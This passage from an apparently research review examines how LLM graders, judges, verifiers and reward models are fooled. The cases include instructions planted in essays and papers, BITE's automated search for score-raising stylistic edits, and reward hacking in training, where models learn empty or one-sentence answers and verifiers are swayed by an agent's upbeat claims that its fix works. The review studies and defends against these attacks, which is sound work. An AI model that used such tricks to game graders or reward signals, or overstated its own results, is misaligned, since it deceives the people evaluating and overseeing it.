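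Other experiments found judges far more resistant. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in 72 student essays and 72 research papers, and had language models grade every version ten times, including one with nothing planted. Across Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, planted instructions raised marks by an average of only 2.6 percentage points. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, whose marks for the longer papers rose by more than 10 points when a long instruction was placed at the beginning or in the middle. Planted instructions raised the marks given by the older GPT-4o mini by nearly 20 points on average.

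Several differences could explain why GPT-5 did so badly on code and GPT-5.2 so well on essays. GPT-5.2 is newer, and the mark for an incorrect program that deserves few marks can rise further than the mark for an essay in the middle of the scale. The wording of the planted text may matter most. Wanjura and colleagues planted orders to override the earlier instructions and give full marks, without inventing a role for the grader, and plain demands had little effect on student code either. The instructor's grading prompt is likely to matter too. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), a planted command added an average of 6.43 marks out of 27, but the grading prompt had no protection against it.

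#### Roles that the instructor assigns

LLM graders have to respond to a role the instructor sets, which is partly why they find it hard to ignore a role planted in a submission. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) varied the role the instructor gave the grader on two real exams with coding questions. On the machine learning exam, marked out of about 65, a lenient role nearly doubled GPT-5.4's average error from 4.3 to 8.3 marks, and nearly all of the larger error was overmarking. On the computer vision exam, marked out of 35, the same role hardly changed GPT-5.5's average error, which was 2.43 marks without it and 2.25 with it.

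The strict role consisted of a sentence that called the grader harsh and two sentences about withholding credit. In three open models, the sentence about harshness alone changed the average error by less than 2 marks out of 35. With the other two sentences added, the error reached 20 to 26 marks, and two of the models gave almost every student zero.

If lenient roles work the same way, a planted role would do little without the explicit demand for full marks. But the demand alone also did little in student code, so inflating a grade may require both. An experiment that crossed the two, as Habibullah and colleagues did for the strict role, would show whether it does.

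### Learning what a judge rewards

All of these attempts used text written in advance. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces BITE, a procedure that searches for stylistic edits that raise an answer's score but keep its meaning. BITE also measures how one judge's score changes after each kind of edit.

BITE treats the choice of edit as a contextual bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines has to divide plays between the one that has paid best so far and those not yet tried enough to judge. "Contextual" means the best choice can depend on the situation, here the question and the current answer. In BITE, the machines are eight edits: a cheerful tone, an invented citation, padding, a claim that the answer is popular, an irrelevant detail, Markdown formatting, a JSON structure and emoji. Each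 round has four steps.

1. BITE picks one of the three best versions so far at random and converts the question and answer into a list of numbers, *x*.
2. For each edit *b*, it calculates xᵀθ_b + α√(xᵀA_b⁻¹x) and chooses the edit with the highest result. The first term is the expected rise in the score, with weights θ_b estimated from earlier rounds. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the matrix A_b accumulates trials of that edit on similar answers. The constant α sets how much to explore.
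3. A small language model makes the edit, and the judge scores the new version.
4. BITE updates its estimates with the change in score and keeps the three best versions.

The result is the highest score found after 25 rounds. The judges were o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. They graded answers to two collections of chatbot questions, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, either by scoring each answer on its own from 1 to 9 or by comparing it with an answer by GPT-4o. A further test used an AI peer-review benchmark. None of the tasks was about grading code, and results for any programming questions are not given separately.

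The table shows the results for factual questions when the judge scored one answer at a time. Success means the score rose by at least one point.

| Method | Tries | AlpacaEval: success | Average rise | Arena-Hard: success | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rewrite for clarity | 1 | 64.1% | 1.38 | 70.2% | 2.17 |
| Repeated rewrites for clarity | 25 | 78.3% | 1.86 | 86.5% | 3.02 |
| The eight edits, chosen at random | 25 | 94.8% | 2.73 | 91.2% | 3.70 |
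| BITE | 25 | 96.0% | 2.85 | 95.8% | 3.82 |

In pairwise comparisons, BITE turned 65% to 79% of verdicts in its favour. The learning contributes little, since choosing the same edits at random does nearly as well. This is not very surprising, because the published algorithm starts afresh for each question and has to estimate hundreds of weights from about three trials per edit. The results mostly show that 25 trials drawn from a varied set of edits find higher scores than repeated polishing does.

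#### Bias or luck

Yang and colleagues also define success as any score higher than the original answer received. With 25 tries, that criterion can't separate bias from noise. Suppose an unbiased judge gives an answer 7 points in 80% of runs, 6 in 10% and 8 in 10%. If someone submits the answer once and then resubmits it unchanged 25 times, the best of the later scores will beat the first about 84% of the time. The average gain, including cases with no improvement, is about 0.9 points. Requiring a gain of at least one point doesn't help when scores are whole numbers.

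Noise is unlikely to explain the whole rise in scores, because repeated rewriting also had 25 tries and gained 0.87 points less on AlpacaEval than random style edits did. But the paper includes no run in which the judge rescored the unchanged answer, so the share due to noise is unknown. Rescoring each winning answer and its original several times would measure that share.

The same gap affects two other findings. Planted instructions raised scores by 0.65 to 1.29 points, less than BITE did, but each was tried only once, while BITE had 25 tries. Answers that succeeded with one judge also often failed with another. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that judges have different biases, but some of those failures could be because the first score was lucky and didn't repeat. Their regression of score changes on text features is better evidence of different biases. Longer answers raised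 scores from all five judges, while special characters raised scores from Gemini and Qwen and lowered them from o3-mini and DeepSeek.

Some of the edits only loosely preserve the answer's meaning. An invented citation adds a falsehood, and GPT-5 rated answers containing one at only 0.72 for similarity to the original, on a scale from −1 to 1. The popularity edit can add a claim that earlier evaluators gave the answer top marks, which is more a message to the judge than a change in style.

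Instructions refined by automated search do not always work better than those people write. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, planted text in students' written answers to 30 questions and counted any higher mark as a success. Instructions written by people raised at least 84% of Gemini 3 Flash's marks in every subject. Instructions that a language model had refined against the same grader raised marks far less often. Li and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't tell from a score alone why an attempt had failed. BITE also had only scores to work from, but it chose edits from a fixed list instead of inventing them.

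The most effective method in that study placed 32 made-up grading examples, each awarding full marks, before the answer and contained no command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted nearly all the direct instructions but was vulnerable to the examples, which look like the sample gradings that instructors often supply.

### Cases outside the laboratory

In the experiments on coursework, researchers planted the text themselves, so the results show how it could affect a mark but not how often students try it. None of these studies documents a student who raised a real course grade this way. OpenAI's *the assignment was to hack the grader* describes an exercise in which students attacked a grader built on GPT-4o mini, but they had been assigned to do so.

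Wanjura and colleagues report that researchers have hidden instructions in their manuscripts to obtain favourable peer reviews. The OECD incident report *Mississippi Professor Uncovers Widespread Student Cheating via AI Detection Trick* (2026) describes an instructor who used the same method on students, hiding a request for an out-of-place word in a midterm assignment. The word appeared in the work of 32 of the 35 students, whose AI tools had followed the instruction.

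The clearest example of leaderboard manipulation is a demonstration from earlier work cited by Yang and colleagues. A "null model", which returns the same fixed text for every question, achieved high win rates on benchmarks with automatic judges. This shows that a ranking can be open to manipulation, but it isn't evidence that a competitor has manipulated one.

Real attempts would be hard to count, even with access to a grader's records. In Wanjura and colleagues' experiment, the frontier models usually resisted the planted instruction but mentioned it in only 1.4% of trials.

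## Judges used to select patches and train models

Developers often have a coding model write many patches for the same issue and keep the one that a judge scores highest. They also use judges' scores as rewards when they train models. Both procedures favour whatever the judge overrates, even if nobody knows what that is or is trying to exploit it.

### How selection magnifies a small bias

Suppose a judge scores each patch like this:

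score = quality + style bonus

Suppose also that quality and the bonus vary independently from one candidate to the next, each following a bell curve. Call their standard deviations q and s. The candidate with the highest score will be above average, and the style bonus accounts for this share of its lead:

s² / (s² + q²)

If q is 10 marks and s is 5, the share is 20%. If the candidates are closer in quality and q is 5, the share rises to 50%, and if q is 2.5, it rises to 80%. The judge is equally biased in all three cases, but there is less difference in quality to outweigh the bias as q falls.

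In this model, the share does not depend on the number of candidates, N, but it would grow with N if quality had a ceiling and the bonus came from a rare feature. Suppose 40% of patches are correct, with a quality of 1, and the rest have a quality of 0. One patch in 20, correct or not, has a feature that earns a bonus of 1.5. Apart from this bonus, the judge makes no mistakes.

| Candidates (N) | Chosen patch has the feature | Chosen patch is correct, without the bonus | Chosen patch is correct, with the bonus |
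|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 19% | 87% | 79% |
| 8 | 34% | 98% | 80% |
| 16 | 56% | over 99.9% | 72% |
| 32 | 81% | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 64 | 96% | over 99.9% | 76% |

At first, extra candidates help because the batch is more likely to contain a correct patch. Beyond about eight, they lower the success rate because the batch is also more likely to contain a faulty patch with the feature, which the judge prefers to any correct patch without it. The success rate recovers at 64 candidates only because at least one patch will probably both be correct and have the feature.

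A bonus of 0.5 could never lift a faulty patch above a correct one, and would only decide between equally good patches. But real judges are often uncertain and may give correct and faulty patches similar marks, in which case even a small bonus can put the faulty patch ahead.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, note that rare superficial features typically appear when N, the number of candidates, is large. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, saw a similar pattern with real patches. Some verifiers they had trained on fewer than 5,000 examples chose worse patches as N rose. Shum and colleagues explain that a larger batch is more likely to include an unusual attempt with a wrongly high score, and one such attempt is enough to make the verifier choose badly. They don't tie these errors to style.

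When one model writes all the candidates, the patches share much of their style, so a preference like the one Faros found between models should partly cancel out. Features that vary from one attempt to the next, such as how confidently the model describes its work, can still affect the judge's choice.

### A verifier that reads the agent's account of its work

Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, examined what one such verifier relied on. Their coding agent made 26 attempts at each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 34.4% of the issues with a single attempt at each, and 64.4% in at least one of the 26 attempts. The verifier, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B trained on successful and failed attempts, scored each attempt without running the code. It received the patch and the trajectory, a record of the agent's written thoughts, commands and their output. The score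 was the probability it gave to "YES" divided by the combined probability of "YES" and "NO".

The researchers then trained other verifiers with parts of this input missing.

| What the verifier received | Verdicts that were right | Issues solved by the chosen patch |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Apparently the same, without the written thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

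The verifier was noticeably worse at choosing patches without the trajectory, even though whether a patch is correct depends only on the patch. Jain and colleagues conclude that the verifier relies heavily on cues other than the patch, especially the agent's thoughts.

The figures support a weaker conclusion. Removing the whole trajectory lowered the result by 5.2 points, or 26 issues. Removing only the thoughts seems to have lowered it by 1.4 points, or seven issues, which could easily be chance. Most of the loss therefore came from removing the commands and their output, which can include the result of a test the agent ran, and that is sound evidence about a patch. If the trajectory had only misled the verifier, removing it would have improved the verifier's choices. An agent that writes that its fix works is presumably right more often than one that gives up, so the thoughts can help on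 average and still mislead in particular cases.

The researchers illustrate such a case with an attention map, which shows the parts of the input that a model draws on most as it produces a word. The verifier had wrongly approved a patch for the mathematics library SymPy. The two passages with the most attention were a list of the agent's supposed achievements and a cheerful announcement that the fix worked. This is weak evidence that the passages led to the approval, because a model can attend to a passage that doesn't change its answer. A direct test would be to delete only the announcement and score the attempt again.

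Selecting patches with both tests and the verifier worked better than using either alone. When the researchers used only tests, which another agent had written, they solved 43.7% of the issues, about the same as with the verifier. For most issues, fewer than a fifth of these tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patch from the top-ranked wrong one.

### Criteria written for one repository

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, cite the R2E-Gym result as a reason to hide the trajectory from their judge. The judge sees the issue, the final patch and a rubric written for that issue. To write the rubric, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and lists criteria under four headings: which parts of the code should change, what the issue requires, whether the patch cheats (for instance by weakening tests), and how the code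 should behave when run. Each criterion has a weight *w* from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then gives each criterion a mark *m* of 0 or 1, and the score is

score = Σ(w × m) / Σw.

The researchers compared this rubric with other ways of choosing among 16 patches per issue. The table shows the percentage of issues that the chosen patch solved.

| Method of choosing | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B |
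|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Patch most similar to the other candidates | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Similarity to an agent's own patch | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5's score from the issue and patch alone | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Repository-specific rubric | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

The rubric did best with both models, although its lead over GPT-5 alone was only about 4 points. Part of that lead may come from information about the repository, which GPT-5 didn't have when it judged without a rubric. Better selection doesn't show that the judge has become less sensitive to superficial features.

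A rubric can even add its own bias. The human-written patches that originally fixed these issues scored well overall but often lost marks for where they made the change, because some rubrics prescribed an exact location and so penalised correct patches that solved the problem elsewhere.

The researchers had GPT-5 review the criteria for 100 issues. Where a patch passed its tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 considered 54% of the failed criteria useful, often because they pointed to a missed cause or an unhandled case. It considered the other 46% overspecified, redundant or otherwise unhelpful. GPT-5 also did the grading, so it may have overlooked some of its own errors.

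### Tests of reward models on code

Developers often use reward models for both selection and training. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten that ranked near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. Each item pairs a better response with a worse one, and the reward model should score the better one higher both before and after an edit. Several of the edits apply only to Python code.

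| Edit | Better program | Worse program |
|---|---|---|
| Minification | Shorter names, no unnecessary spaces | Shorter names, no unnecessary spaces |
| Same comment | `# bad` after every line | `# bad` after every line |
| Opposite comments | `# bad` after every line | `# good` after every line |
| Appended code | The worse program added at the end | The better program added at the end |

Comparing rankings makes some of these edits fairer tests. Minified code is harder to read and may deserve a lower score, but the edit affects both programs equally, so their ranking should stay the same. The appended code never runs, because every program in the collection ends with a `return` statement. After this edit, both candidates contain the same code in a different order, and the reward model has to identify which part runs.

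Accuracy often fell substantially across the 28 kinds of edit, many of them to ordinary text, and sometimes dropped below the 50% expected from guessing. Wu and colleagues also trained a standard reward model for comparison. In the category that combines code with arithmetic, it ranked 86.6% of the original pairs correctly and 65.9% of the edited ones. The second figure is an average that includes general edits such as typing errors and added quotation marks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the comments or minification.

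Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, got a more reassuring result for code. They measured changes in confidence, which can reveal a weakness before the ranking changes. If the better response has reward r₁ and the worse one r₂, the reward model's confidence in the right order is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If the better response has a reward of 2.0 and the worse one 1.0, the confidence is 0.73. If an edit lowers the better response's reward to 1.2, the ranking is still right, but the confidence falls to 0.55. The researchers compared the confidence for each pair before and after an edit and divided the average fall by the standard deviation of the changes. To test whether a fall could be due to chance, they repeatedly flipped the signs of randomly chosen changes and recalculated the result.

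Researchers tested 26 reward models on items altered by ten kinds of edit. Five changed the user's request, for instance by adding typing errors or an irrelevant link. The other five changed the responses, for instance by using synonyms, adding detail or Markdown formatting, or translating them. On chat items, 22 of the 26 models lost a significant amount of confidence after at least one kind of edit. Significant losses were much rarer on code and mathematics.

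This fits the idea that superficial features matter less when a question has a definite answer. But Zang and colleagues chose ten edits suited to prose, and none was designed to add false comments or unused functions to a program. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Moon and colleagues' findings about weaknesses in judges of contest programs.

### When the judge supplies the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, receives a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat the attempts that earned the most. Many systems compare each reward with the average for the same task. Suppose a judge correctly gives 0 to three wrong answers but mistakenly gives 1 to a fourth, which is empty. The average is 0.25, so the empty answer scores 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. Training then makes empty answers more likely, even though the judge was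 right about three of the four.

Unlike choosing the best of N patches, training changes the model that writes them, so the effect of the judge's error builds up. Suppose there is one empty answer for every 1,000 others, and the judge accepts all empty answers but only a fifth of the rest. If each round of training made the model reproduce the mix of accepted answers, the ratio of empty answers to others would rise fivefold per round, and about three quarters of the answers would be empty after five rounds. Real training takes smaller steps, but an error that would rarely appear in a test of the judge can still become dominant.

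#### Empty answers in mathematics

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) observed this in training on mathematics. The researchers first searched for short texts that would make a judge accept a wrong answer. The judge compares a response with the known solution and answers yes or no. The search used words to which the judge assigned high probability at the start of a solution, because a model in training might also write them. The texts it found included ordinary filler and fragments of formatting, none of which solved the problem.

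In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and problem set, more than 90% of the problems had at least one such text in the pool that fooled the judge when it replaced the whole answer. This overstates the risk from any single text, because a pool can contain hundreds, and the median text fooled the judge 30% of the time. The texts worked less well when placed after a genuine wrong solution, where the average success rate ranged from zero for two judges to 58% for the most vulnerable one.

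The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with Qwen3-30B as its judge and without showing it any of these texts. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of the model's 8,000 answers. Five of ten runs collapsed on one set of problems and three of ten on another. Of the wrongly accepted answers, 88% were empty. No runs collapsed after the researchers trained the judge to reject misleading texts.

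Model size made a difference. Over three runs, a 7B model got 96, 164 and 191 wrong answers past the same judge, all below the threshold for a collapse. The known texts fooled another judge, general-verifier, less than 4% of the time, yet all five runs that used it collapsed. It approved solutions that broke off before giving an answer, after apparently making up the answer itself. This error appeared only when a model trained against the judge, so a stress test with a fixed list of edits can miss errors like it.

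The tasks were mathematical, so the results don't show how often the same thing happens with code. A simple rule can reject an empty patch, but a faulty patch that looks like ordinary work would be harder to catch.

#### Models that ignored style until training

A judge that ignores superficial edits can still be a poor guide for training. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They edited solutions to math problems and measured how much two models' scores changed. The table shows the average changes in these scores, which run from 0 to 1.

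| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the steps wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the steps shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Pair the solution with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Changes of wording and length barely affected either model's scores, but both models were much less reliable about logic. Skywork's score fell by only 0.15 on average after a false assumption was introduced, and neither model's score fell much when the solution answered a different question. (The paper describes Skywork as reliably penalising this mismatch, which seems inconsistent with its average of −0.20.) In Chen and colleagues' terms, such a judge has a high S because harmless edits barely change its scores, and a low R because many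 meaningful edits barely change them either.

Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5B model on problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, using scores from a process reward model as the only reward. With the Qwen reward model, the model learned to write only one sentence, saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mathematical error, so it received the maximum reward, but accuracy fell to zero. With a 1.5B version of Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%.

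To find out how much of the Skywork reward depended on style, the researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions to new problems and kept the mathematics the same. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the model before training. Style therefore accounts for

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%

of the gain. The other 57% survived rephrasing but was not a sign of correct reasoning either, given how few problems the model solved.

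The 43% seems to contradict the finding that reward models ignore style. One possible explanation is that the edits made only ordinary changes of wording, whereas training could find the unusual wording that the reward model overrated most. The reward model's size may matter too, because the researchers tested the edits on the 7B version of Skywork but trained against the 1.5B version. The problems were also very hard for the small model being trained, which left it few chances to earn rewards with correct solutions.

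#### Coding agents

Shum and colleagues trained coding agents with verifiers that don't run code. They compared two early verifiers that seemed equally good at selecting patches, raising the share of solved issues by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training improved the agent steadily when verifier A provided the rewards, but became unstable and collapsed when verifier B did.

Selection depends only on which attempt gets the top score, but training uses the scores of all attempts. A verifier that gives one good patch the top score and scores the others almost at random will therefore work well for selection but poorly for training. To detect this, Shum and colleagues use the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Verifier A's AUC was higher by 0.095.

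They also measured calibration, which is how well scores match actual success rates. If 60% of the attempts with scores around 0.9 succeed, the verifier is off by 0.3 at that level. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps over all levels, weighted by the number of attempts at each. Verifier A's error was about a third of verifier B's. Because A was better on both measures, the comparison can't show which advantage prevented the collapse.

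The researchers used these measures to develop their final verifier, SWE-RM, and compared agents trained with different rewards. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent solved on four other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Reward from tests | Reward from SWE-RM | Reward from a poorly calibrated verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Live (Lite) | 20.0 | 20.4 | 12.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 33.3 | 33.0 | 21.0 |
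| Multi-SWE-bench Mini | 18.5 | 18.8 | 10.0 |
| Terminal Bench | 30.0 | 31.3 | 15.0 |

An accurate verifier was about as useful as tests. The poorly calibrated verifier selected patches about as well as the accurate one, but training with it produced much weaker agents. A team that checked its judge only by having it choose among finished patches would not predict this difference.

Shum and colleagues attribute the collapse to unreliable scores in general rather than to a bias toward certain comments, names or structures. Their experiment shows that a bad judge can ruin the training of a coding agent, but it doesn't show an agent learning to write in a style that the judge scores highly. Researchers could check for that by adapting the rephrasing test that Tiwari and colleagues used. They would rewrite the trained agent's patches in a different style, run the rewritten patches to confirm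 that their behaviour is unchanged, and measure how far the judge's scores fall.

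## Remedies and what they cost

A team that finds a bias in its judge can change the judge's input, change how it reaches a verdict, or retrain it. The team can also run the code, or keep the judge as it is and draw weaker conclusions from its scores. Researchers have measured at least one remedy of each kind, but seldom more than one on the same task. Most of the remedies reduce accuracy somewhat, cost money, or both.

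### Changing what the judge reads

A script can delete every comment and rename the variables `var1`, `var2` and so on, in order of appearance, before the judge sees a program. Two versions that differ only in comments and variable names then become the same text, so any difference between their verdicts is random. However, the verdicts may be less accurate. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, removing comments lowered the accuracy of twelve judges by about one percentage point on average. Neutral names may reduce accuracy more, since they lowered GPT-4o's by about seven points when Le and colleagues had it predict what contest programs print.

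Thornton tested four defences on four of the commercial models that had reviewed vulnerable programs containing misleading comments. The last column shows the number of flaws that the models missed without a defence but found with one.

| Defence | Flaws found | Missed flaws recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | – |
| Remove all comments | 93.2% | 17 of 57 |
| Warn the model about suspicious comments | 95.1% | 0 of 57 |
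| Review with and without comments, and keep every flaw found | 96.1% | 20 of 57 |
| Supply the findings of a static analyser | 96.9% | 27 of 57 |

DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93.0% to 89.0% when comments were removed. Thornton concludes that removing comments hurts weaker models because they rely on the context, but results from one model are weak support for a general claim. DeepSeek had also found 89.0% of the flaws in code that never had comments, so removing them only returned it to its earlier rate, and the difference between 89.0% and 93.0% was not significant.

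The table also overstates the benefit of every defence. Warnings about suspicious comments seem to have raised detection by 2.6 points, yet they recovered none of the missed flaws. Both can be true only if the rates with and without the defence cover different sets of items. The models' rates with a defence all match whole numbers of detections out of 290, while each model's rate without one comes from at most 100 programs. The larger set probably counts the first 30 programs several times, because only those carried the elaborate comments. The models found those 30 easier on average than the rest. The count of 57 misses is also hard to explain, since the published baseline rates imply only about 27 for these four models. Static analysis still looks like the best of the four defences, but its real gain is probably closer to 2 points than to 4.

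Thornton's prompt named a suspected flaw and a line number, then asked the model whether the finding was real. The model could therefore check a specific claim instead of searching for any flaw, and this needed only one call. However, every program in the collection contained a flaw, and Thornton had confirmed that static analysers could detect all of them, so a model that simply agreed with the analyser would have scored well. Thornton did not measure false alarms.

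A tool that gives wrong results can do harm, and the models Liu and Gao tested checked false alarms more readily than false assurances. It therefore seems safer to give the judge an analyser's warnings but leave out any statement that it found nothing wrong.

Reviewing each program twice doubles the cost. Keeping every flaw reported in either review will raise detection even if the reviews differ only by chance, and it will also keep the false alarms from both.

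The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to treat all comments as untrusted. When Thornton tested five commercial models with the ordinary prompt, adversarial comments led them to miss 14 flaws they had found in uncommented code. The number was 4 with the warning and 10 with a prompt that prescribed a fixed method of tracing data through the program. Some of the original 14 misses were probably noise. A similar instruction hardly helped GPT-4o when it had to predict a program's output without reasoning first.

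### Changing how the judge reaches a verdict

Moon and colleagues tried having the judge write tests before giving a verdict. In the first call, Gemini 2.0 Flash was given only the task and wrote at least three inputs with their expected outputs. In the second, it was given the program and those tests, and worked out whether the program would pass by reasoning alone, without running the code.

The table gives the results on Python programs. Each cell shows the acceptance rate, or the change in it, first for correct programs and then for wrong ones.

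| Edit | Usual prompt | Tests first |
|---|---|---|
| None (acceptance rate) | 79.7 / 36.5 | 63.8 / 30.3 |
| Claim of correctness | +8.4 / +11.7 | +8.1 / +6.7 |
| Expert author | +1.6 / +3.3 | +3.6 / +1.0 |
| Beginner author | −3.7 / −4.3 | −0.6 / +0.7 |
| False description | −10.9 / −13.0 | −3.3 / −3.4 |
| Random names | +4.6 / +11.7 | +5.7 / +7.4 |
| Unused function | +1.9 / +6.7 | +4.0 / +5.2 |

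The mean absolute deviation fell from 5.2 to 4.2 points on correct programs and from 8.4 to 4.1 on wrong ones. Most of the improvement came in cases with false descriptions, probably because the model worked out the expected outputs before it saw the program, so comments could no longer influence them. The comment "correct code" still had much of its effect.

With this remedy, average accuracy on unedited programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%, and d′, which measures how well the judge tells correct programs from wrong ones, fell from 1.18 to 0.87. The judge now rejected more than a third of the correct programs. The model may have written wrong expected outputs or made mistakes in tracing the code, and the study does not separate the two.

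Tests first was less biased than the usual prompt, but for all six edits it had lower average accuracy over correct and wrong edited programs. With the claim of correctness, for example, its accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 70.0% for the usual prompt. A team might still choose tests first if accepting faulty code does much more harm than rejecting good code, but a stricter threshold might achieve the same result with one call.

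Running the tests would at least remove the tracing mistakes. The expected outputs could still be wrong.

#### Swapping the order and abstaining

A team using a pairwise judge can present each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judge calls, and then either average the results or abstain when the two verdicts differ. Averaging cancels a constant preference for one position. Abstaining makes the remaining verdicts more reliable but leaves fewer of them.

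Take the earlier example of a judge that is right in 82% of calls when the better candidate comes first and in 42% when it comes second, or 62% overall. If its errors in the two calls are independent, it gives the same choice in both orders for only 45% of pairs, and it is right on 77% of those:

share kept = 0.82 × 0.42 + 0.18 × 0.58 = 0.45

accuracy on kept pairs = (0.82 × 0.42) / 0.45 = 0.77

A judge's errors in the two orders are usually correlated, because a pair that is hard to judge in one order is also hard in the other. The gain in accuracy should therefore be smaller than if the errors were independent.

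In the comparison of judges with developers' choices, the share of usable verdicts varied widely between judges. For chat, the published agreement rates imply that Atla Selene 1 was consistent on about 36% of pairs and GPT-5 mini on about 88%. Each agreed with the developer on about two thirds of its consistent pairs. A team that kept only the consistent verdicts would get about equally accurate verdicts from both judges, but more than twice as many from GPT-5 mini.

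Swapping the order of the candidates can't remove a cue that stays attached to one of them. Abstaining when the judge reports low confidence may not catch it either, because in *Bias in the Loop* a note about a confident tone overturned even a confident verdict.

A pointwise judge sees one program at a time, so there is no order to swap. It could instead judge each program with and without comments, and a person could review any program whose two verdicts differ. This takes two calls, as Thornton's double review does, but keeps the disagreements visible.

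### Retraining the judge

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li and colleagues trained judges of mathematics to reject the short texts that had fooled them. Each judge received 10,000 examples, half of which it should accept. The other half contained the misleading texts alone, the same texts inside plausible solutions, and ordinary wrong answers. The training changed only a small set of weights added to each judge.

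The researchers then tested the judges on texts they had found using other model families. The table shows how often the judges accepted a wrong answer when one of these texts replaced the whole response.

| Judge | Before training | Misleading texts sampled at random | Equal exposure to nine kinds of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 98.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained for judging | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
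| Omni-Judge | 30.4% | 32.3% | 10.0% |

Random sampling didn't help Omni-Judge because two kinds of text made up most of its training pool. Giving each kind equal weight lowered the rate to 10.0%, and the rate was about 12% on 3,954 texts from a new search.

Training on more examples could make the judge accept more wrong answers. Omni-Judge accepted 4.0% of the wrong answers after training on ten texts chosen to cover all nine kinds, but 99.9% after training on fifty texts, mostly from the two common kinds. Training on only five texts gave the lowest rate, 1.3%, but the judge then accepted just 83.5% of correct answers. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact figures may not repeat. They do show that a team has to test a retrained judge on correct answers and on kinds of text missing from its training.

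Retraining the judge also helped in reinforcement learning. The original Qwen3-30B judge accepted an average of 655 wrong answers per run, out of 8,000, from the model in training, while the retrained judge accepted an average of 42. Over 20 runs on two sets of problems, the number of empty answers the judge accepted fell from 11,594 to 74.

All of this concerns mathematics, with a known solution in the prompt. To apply the method to comments in code, a team would need training data in which correct and faulty programs carry the same comments. If the comment "correct code" appeared only on faulty programs, the judge could learn to reject any program containing it instead of favoring such programs.

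### Running the code

Tests can keep a judge's preferences from deciding the outcome. Jain and colleagues solved 43.7% of issues when they chose among 26 patches using tests alone, and 42.8% using a trained verifier alone. Combining the two methods solved 51.0%, while perfect selection would have solved 64.4%.

The procedure first keeps the patches that the verifier ranks highest, then drops those that break more of the project's existing tests than the others do. Each remaining patch gets

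score = number of generated tests passed + verifier's probability that the patch is correct.

The probability never exceeds 1, so in practice it only breaks ties. If patches A and B each pass eight tests and have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.90, B beats A. A third patch that passes seven tests with a probability of 0.99 loses to both.

A biased verifier can still affect the result at two points. Generated tests often fail to separate the best correct patch from the best wrong one, so the verifier decides between them. The verifier can also exclude a correct patch before any test runs. Jain and colleagues kept this initial filtering because it raised the result from 49.8% to 51.0%, probably by removing bad patches that faulty tests would have favoured. For a small share of issues, up to a tenth of the generated tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

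Generating more tests can be better value than generating more patches. Going from 16 to 21 patches raised the share of issues solved from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more runs of the test-writing agent raised it to 49.3% and usually cost less.

#### A reviewer that can run checks

Another option is to give the reviewer access to the running project. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.7-Plus review the work of seven coding models. The reviewer started afresh, ran its own checks and sent its findings back to the coding model, which could then revise its work.

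Depending on the instructions, this raised the share of tasks solved by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and by 3.9 to 6.6 on SWE-bench Verified. The total cost was 1.13 to 1.25 times the original on Terminal-Bench and at most 1.04 times on SWE-bench Verified. Refusing to let the coding model finish until it had checked its own work cost more, about 1.5 to 1.8 times the original, and usually gained less.

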